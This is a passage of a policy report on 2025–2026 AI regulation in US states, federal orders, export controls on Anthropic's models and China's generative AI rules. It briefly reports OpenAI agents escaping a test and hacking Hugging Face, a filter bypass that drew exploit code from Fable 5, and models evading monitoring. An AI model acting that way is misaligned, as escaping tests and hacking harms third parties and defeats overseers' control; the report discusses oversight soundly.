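SB 53 also includes a growth measure, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but work on it could start only once the legislature funded it.

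New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started as a tougher bill, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. Colorado's 2024 act instead dealt with discrimination by AI in decisions about people's lives, and resembled the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

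| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Colorado, 2024 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of frontier models, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Largely the same developers | Developers and users of AI for decisions on jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; assess impacts; tell people and let them appeal |
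| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $20,000 per violation |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Planned for June 2026; never took effect |

Illinois has since gone further than California and New York by requiring an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. Its legislature passed the bill almost unanimously, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

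### The order against state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. With no federal law in prospect, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December to restrain the states. An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits, federal money and the powers of other agencies.

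The stated aim of the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) is "global AI dominance" through a light national framework. Trump argued that 50 sets of state rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, and that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models. The order criticises only one state law by name, Colorado's.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to the roughly $20 billion left in the federal broadband programme after it pays for the networks. Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that had no such law or agreed not to enforce it.

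Trump's order would withhold broadband money from states for having AI rules, whereas the 1984 drinking-age law withheld highway money from states for lacking a safety rule. The order's legal basis is weaker, because Congress wrote the drinking-age condition into law, while the president added this one to money Congress had already provided. By mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of withholding anything, ABC News reported, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

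On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override conflicting state laws. The framework has no legal force of its own. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the group calling it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

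The order had also required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain within 90 days when that law overrides state AI laws. On 1 July, more than three months late, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a proposed statement, which relies on the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The FTC argues that if a state makes a company adjust its hiring software so that the scores do not disadvantage a protected group, and the adjusted scores are less accurate, selling them as accurate would deceive the buyer. In its view, the company could not obey both laws, so the federal one would prevail.

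The argument has two weak points. A company could obey both laws by explaining the adjustment, since it would then deceive no one. The argument also assumes that the unadjusted score is the true one, which is doubtful if the software learned from biased hiring decisions. The privacy group told the FTC that the agency has no authority to override state law, and a policy statement would not bind the courts in any case. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that the proposal also centred on a Colorado law that the state had already repealed.

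### Why Colorado rewrote its act

Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's act in court before it took effect. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The legislature replaced the act before any court decided whether it was lawful.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required employers that use software to rank applicants to run a risk-management programme, assess the software's effects every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The replacement drops those duties and concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, 2026). Applicants will still learn that software influenced the decision, but the employer will not have to check the software for bias beforehand. The new act applies to decisions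 made from 1 January 2027.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. This description is generous, because the old act's central duty already concerned a result, discrimination. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, but a rejected applicant who suspects bias will have less evidence.

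The timing suggests that federal pressure mattered, but state deadlines could also explain the speed. Sponsors introduced the bill four days after the court's order, and both chambers had passed it by 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The legislative session was about to end and the old act was due to take effect on 30 June, so legislators who disliked that act had to hurry whether or not anyone had sued.

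Colorado's politicians had long disliked the state's 2024 AI act. Polis signed it with "reservations", and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, months before Trump's order (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. Several task forces worked on the subject before the rewrite, according to a summary by the legislature's staff (Vivek, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The House passed the new bill by 57 votes to 6 (PPC Land, 2026), and the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado testified for it (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). That testimony suggests the bill was not simply a surrender to the White House, though the group may have preferred a weaker law to one that the courts might strike down.

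Worries about growth within Colorado therefore explain the direction of the change better than the federal campaign does. The lawsuits probably sped up the change and weakened the position of those who wanted to keep the old duties. New York and Illinois faced the same executive order without the same opposition at home, and both went ahead with frontier AI laws.

### From a ceiling to a floor in Congress

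In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A federal version would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

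That federal version used SB 53's revenue threshold and its figures for catastrophic harm, and state attorneys general could have enforced it. Its maximum penalty was $1 million a day, while California's is $1 million per violation. A company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could have owed up to $30 million under the draft, compared with $1 million in California if a court counted the failure as one violation.

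The main objection to the draft was that states could add nothing to it. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned a floor into a federal ceiling. This restriction matters more for AI than for slower-moving fields because Congress might take years to respond to a new danger, and states could not act in the meantime.

The sponsors then moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits. The bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws and their rules on users of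 AI, the protection of minors and government purchasing.

On 19 November Trahan proposed floor preemption, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stand. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a floor would preserve New York's 72-hour limit and override a state's 30-day limit, whereas a ceiling would override New York's. It is harder to say which law protects people more when the rules differ in kind. For instance, a state might require fewer audits but publish their results, and courts would probably have to decide.

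Neither version is close to becoming law. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a floor more likely to pass there, though a bill would still need to pass the Senate and get the president's signature.

### The case for one national rule

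Supporters of strict regulation can favor a single national rule too, because a model released in California is available in every state on the same day, and a cyberattack or a pathogen would not stop at a state border. The federal government also has the classified knowledge needed to test for such dangers.

Conflicting state laws also cause problems. Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending nationwide, over 130 of them in New York, and that one or two large states would in effect set the rules for everyone. Voters in smaller states would have no say in those rules. California's legislators accepted a version of this argument, since SB 53 stops the state's cities and counties from adopting new rules on frontier AI and gives way where federal law overrides it.

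The argument is much weaker against frontier laws than against the many other bills. Most pending bills never pass, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the frontier laws passed in California, New York and Illinois share the same core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, though the institute generally favours light regulation. The laws also exempt small companies from the heavier duties, so Trump's point about start-ups hardly applies to these laws. It applies better to laws like Colorado's, which could have affected any firm that used AI to hire people.

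The 2025 moratorium and the December order would have removed or discouraged state rules while no federal standard existed to keep some protection in place. Obernolte and Trahan's draft addressed this objection. Trahan's floor would address both this objection and Carson's, but it would give up much of the uniformity that made a national rule attractive to developers.

### The first year of SB 53

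SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and OpenAI published its framework in May. The company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It did publish assessments under an older framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control.

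The dispute tests the main idea of the law, which lets developers write their own rules and holds them to those rules. If OpenAI can satisfy its legal framework with a different document, the promise means little. But strict enforcement would give every developer a reason to promise less. The $1 million penalty is also small. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, whereas the EU can fine developers up to 3%. Only the state attorney general can sue.

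In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported. That fits the law's definitions. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in where a company loses data but nobody is hurt can easily fall outside all of these definitions. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

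This gap existed from the start, so drift did not cause it. Legislators mentioned loss of control in the law's opening findings but set a high bar for reporting it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. Trump's December order cannot have caused the gap, because Newsom had signed SB 53 more than two months earlier. The likelier cause is resistance from industry and from Newsom, who had already vetoed a stricter bill. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. The law's new protections cover only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

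The hack changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. The company had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) takes a more patient view, describing SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. It says California still has to settle basic questions, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Some contributors now work for organisations with a stake in the answers, including the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

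Like the EU's threshold, the law's threshold of 10^26 operations can drift as training becomes more efficient. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to act on its advice. From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. A low total would be weak evidence of safety, because the best-known escape of 2026 did not count as an incident.

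## United States: the voluntary testing order that hardened

While it was fighting state AI laws, the Trump administration added a safety provision of its own. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let the government test their most capable models before release and rules out compulsory licences. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off for every customer worldwide.

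### A testing office under a new name

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before and after release. Trump revoked Biden's AI order but kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had long used national security as a cover for regulation.

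The testing grew under the new name. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). Developers took part by choice, as in Britain.

### How 90 days became 30

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. By June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026). No law required Anthropic to hold Mythos back, and the next developer with such a model could have released it.

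The White House drafted an order on early government access to models like this. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives in the Oval Office. The White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders.

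The loudest objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Some opponents also feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. The accounting firm EY reports that the administration shelved the draft after White House officials and industry raised concerns about innovation. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days.

The cut is a well-documented case of growth policy weakening a safety provision before its adoption, since the objections to the review's length are on record and the final text shortened it from 90 days to 30. The effect on safety is less clear. Nobody has shown what a 90-day review would find that a 30-day review would miss, although the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks.

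### What the order sets up

The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and several other agencies to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

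A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The arrangement is meant to give banks, hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems before the public gets the model.

The 30 days are therefore counted back from the first release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 March and to everyone on 1 May, the government can have it from 30 January, three months before the public does. If the developer skips the partner stage, the government may have it only a month before the public.

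The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the next budget.

Section 3(c) of the order contains only a narrow bar on compulsory licensing. It says that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing or permit requirement for new models. Section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The order thus stopped officials from using it as the basis for a licence, but not from finding another basis.

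A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, although the testing continued. Tillipman thinks the administration was wrong to give the NSA the decisive role. She would prefer that CAISI publish the standard and the testing method while the NSA supplied the classified details. Some secrecy is sensible under either design, because publishing the test questions would let developers train models to pass.

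### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that blocked many requests about hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Three days later Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either version. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

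| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both | |
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences; Anthropic disables both | |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 | OpenAI limits the launch to selected partners at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public | |
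| 8 July | | Axios reports government approval for a broad launch |

Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable 5's filters. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because weaker models could do the same, including Anthropic's own cheapest model and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anthropic is right, the controls added little security, because the Commerce Department cannot switch off a Chinese model.

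Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, and the government published no evidence of its own to check it against. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's "evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

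In response, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also refuses more harmless programming requests.

### Export law and a model nobody ships

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the bureau can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau has often sent such letters to American firms that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains.

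The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

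American export law can also apply when nothing leaves the country. Under the deemed export rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian colleague in the same office has exported them to Canada. The letter used this rule to cover foreign users inside the United States.

The rule probably does not cover the use of an AI model. It applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner, but a Fable user types a question, receives an answer and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The bureau said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Members of Congress have proposed a bill to bring such remote access under export law, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it. The regulation on military intelligence also applies to a short list of countries,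 while the letter covered all foreign nationals, including Canadians.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best available reply, that access to a model may in time give away much of the technology. Foreign laboratories can send the model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the same regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed export rule, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from them.

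No court has settled whether the bureau exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the bureau had done so. The company dropped the suit once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Growth policy contributed to the weak legal basis. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have added the weights of advanced models to the list of controlled items. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. The rule covered weights, not remote use, so it would not have justified the letter either. But it would have given officials a public category of controlled models to build on. Without one, they had to improvise in June 2026.

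The letter is a fairly clear example of conversion. Officials took an instrument designed to keep goods and know-how from foreign militaries and used it to recall a product from American offices as well. The purpose was partly the original one, since foreign intelligence services could use a model that writes hacking tools, and Mayer Brown accepts that the bureau's concern had some factual basis. But the letter changed what the instrument controlled and how many people it shut out.

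### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June, after 18 days, a third letter lifted the controls on both versions.

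*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that in the third letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also announced that it would give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, assign staff to the testing, and provide computing power for it.

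Anthropic had cooperated voluntarily since 2024, but it now faced a penalty if it stopped. The penalty applied only to Anthropic, and its terms came from private letters that neither Congress nor any agency had turned into a general rule.

### OpenAI's launch and the framework nobody published

OpenAI received no such letter. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. OpenAI described the delay as a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process.

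That process was due by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy that the document stayed private.

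The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders therefore could not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Sharing had already become a problem for Britain in September, when the White House asked two developers to hold new models back from the British testing institute.

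### Licence, partnership or promise

Many critics think the government has created a licensing system without a law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Conner for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Officials decided who could use GPT-5.6 first and when everyone else could, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The article calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order. Legally, they did not contradict it, because the order's promise covers only its own section, but that distinction would matter little to a developer planning a launch.

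Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for this reading. Asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer might still wonder how much cooperation protects it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received the letter even though it had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

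Tillipman expects most of the pressure to come from government purchasing. If an agency buying an AI coding assistant gives extra points to bidders whose model has been through the review, taking part is still voluntary, but a developer that refuses will lose contracts, and so will companies that build its model into their products. The government's security checks for cloud services similarly started as guidance, became a practical condition for selling to federal agencies, and were later written into statute. Tillipman published this forecast about AI in June, before the framework existed.

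The White House describes the same order as a middle way. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts working in partnership with industry to what it calls Biden's top-down approach. Altman said that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. There is a good case for this view, because agencies could start within weeks on a danger that had appeared in April and could use secret knowledge about foreign hackers that no private auditor has. The companies' praise is weaker evidence, since supporting a voluntary scheme can help them avoid a compulsory one.

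Others object that the scheme is too weak. Developers can decline to take part, and those that do take part need not act on the results. The Congressional Research Service adds that the government might define covered models too narrowly. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) says that without binding government checks, the minimum safety standard consists of developers' own promises. It proposes a system in which private verifiers may one day help but only the government imposes penalties.

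The complaints that the arrangement is a licence and that it is too weak concern different situations. Officials have shown that they can stop a release in an afternoon when they want to, but when they are not interested, the developer has no duty to do anything. A rule that bound both sides would address both complaints. Anthropic asked for something like this on the day it switched Fable off, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

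Discretion on this scale also invites favouritism. In February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. A court temporarily blocked these measures, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California later described the government's record of reasons as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). When the export letter followed in June, some observers suspected that officials were singling the company out again.

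The evidence that the June controls were a punishment is mixed. The government gave Anthropic a legal order and OpenAI only a request, although Anthropic says an OpenAI model could find the same flaws. But Anthropic had publicly described Mythos as better at hacking than any other model, the government also delayed OpenAI two weeks later, and it lifted Anthropic's controls within three weeks. The administration says it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Published criteria would let outsiders check that claim and would protect officials from unfair suspicion.

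### A promise without a penalty

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump published that day under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

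Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the four layers that the companies promised:

- controls on frontier models
- internal monitoring
- independent audits
- oversight by the company's board

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor what a model can do and how well it follows human intentions, and should keep it from hacking into systems. The staff responsible for the controls must have enough authority to carry them out. An independent board committee reviews reports on how the controls are working.

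The third and fourth layers address the risk that executives who want to launch can overrule a company's own safety staff. The New York Times reported that week that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. A board committee would hear of such a warning only if the internal reports mentioned it, so its oversight depends heavily on who writes them.

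The White House announced no way to enforce the commitment. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The FTC could in principle bring a case for deceiving consumers against a company that publicly promises audits and then skips them, but Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the commitment as a largely positive step towards self-regulation. The article comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes new regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the commitment "a start".

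It is unclear whether a law will follow. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, while Duball describes the accord as a stopgap by a president who still opposes legislation. The government first asked, then compelled one company in June, and returned to asking in September. This differs from the steady progress from advice to regulation that Doern and Wilson described.

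### Risks outside the order

The classified benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus would not become a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI can still test for biological misuse under its agreements, and Anthropic has promised early access to models that advance any field relevant to national security. But the order gives biologists and hospitals no early warning like the one it arranges for software. The rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help reduce the same danger, were already overdue.

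The benchmark also leaves out loss of control, because it tests whether a model can hack when asked to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been asked to, and a test of skill might have scored them highly without revealing this behaviour. The September commitment does cover loss of control, but only as a promise. General law is being tested in court, where an advocacy group and a law firm have sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, arguing that an agent's autonomy is no defence.

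The order also does little about models that a company uses only internally. Developers may ask about a model in development, but the period of government access is counted back from the date the model is released to partners. A model that stays inside the company has no such date, and it may be writing the code for its successor. ARI proposes that developers report to the government every quarter on how far AI is automating their research, and within four business days of any major change.

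The order probably focuses on hacking because Mythos, which prompted it, showed that hacking was an immediate danger. Little else was in place because of growth policy. Trump had revoked Biden's order, partly for the sake of innovation, and that order had also covered biological weapons, models that copy themselves and models that developers did not plan to release. In June 2026 Trump restored only the part about hacking, on a voluntary basis. For biological misuse, loss of control and internal use, the binding American rules are now those of states such as California, whose frontier laws the administration wants Congress to override.

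## China: binding rules for public AI services, loosened before adoption

Anyone who wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first submit it to a government review, which no British, American or EU law requires of a general chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), the country's internet regulator, published a strict draft of the rule on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. On 10 July it issued a looser final version with six other agencies.

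### The draft and the final text

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is a translation of the final text.

| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI, and services to the public | Services to the public; research and in-house use are exempt |
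| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
| Assessment and filing | All services to the public | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Illegal output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop it promptly, retrain the model and report to the authorities |
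| Overuse | Prevent dependence among all users | Prevent dependence among minors |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | Providers sign an agreement with registered users |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | None of its own; regulators can still suspend a service |

The change in scope may be smaller than it looks, because the draft's Chinese wording can also be read as covering only those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. If so, the final text only made an existing limit explicit. Dropping the identity rule also changed little, because separate rules on synthetic content already required identity checks.

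The softer wording on accuracy matters more. If a chatbot gave the wrong date for a battle, its provider would have broken the draft rule. Under the final text, the provider is at fault only if it did too little to prevent errors. Language models sometimes invent facts, so no developer could have met the draft's standard, and even a regulator with no interest in growth would have had to change it.

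Some duties became stricter. Providers must now report illegal content to the authorities, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. The adopted rules kept the ban on content that incites subversion or separatism and the duty to uphold "core socialist values".

The draft had one article supporting innovation. The final text has several, which give development and security equal weight and encourage Chinese chips, shared computing power and public collections of training data. They set no budgets or deadlines.

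### Who signed the final version

The negotiations between the seven agencies are not public, so outsiders can only infer each agency's aims from its responsibilities and the clauses that match them. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had the most obvious interest in the articles on chips and computing power. The science and education ministries oversee many of the laboratories that the research exemption protects. The broadcasting regulator kept control of its field because existing rules on news, film and television take precedence. The Ministry of Public Security, which investigates online crime, had less reason to want looser rules.

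Companies and the public had also commented on the draft until 10 May. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, attributes several changes to those comments and reports that the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, seven weeks before publication. On 28 April, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, had called for attention to general AI and for a good environment for innovation.

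Growth policy therefore probably explains the promotional articles and some of the loosening, but officials would have dropped the guarantee of accuracy anyway. The same leaders were in power throughout, so a change of government cannot be the cause. Officials weakened the provision before it applied to anyone, as happened with the EU's greening payment and the American order on testing, but in China the review before release remained binding.

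### How a service gets its filing number

The CAC built the review from two older instruments. One was a 2018 security assessment for online services that could sway public opinion, such as forums. The other was a register of recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news or video feed. This is conversion, since the regulator turned tools for supervising online media into a check on AI models.

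A company first tests its own service, then files the results through its local cyberspace office. The national CAC completes the filing and publishes a list of filed services. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were also testing models from Alibaba, ByteDance and others with batches of questions, many of them political. An app that just calls an already filed model only has to register with the local office. Apps must display the model's name and filing number.

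By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 services and registered 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps as of 31 October 2026. New service filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month from January to October 2026.

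The tests follow a national standard that took effect in November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The company writes at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out bad answers and updates them every month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, so a model can pass with 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions.

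The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model cannot pass by refusing every sensitive question. Checkers also sample at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

The standard is formally voluntary, although it was written to support the filing process. CSET doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Several of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

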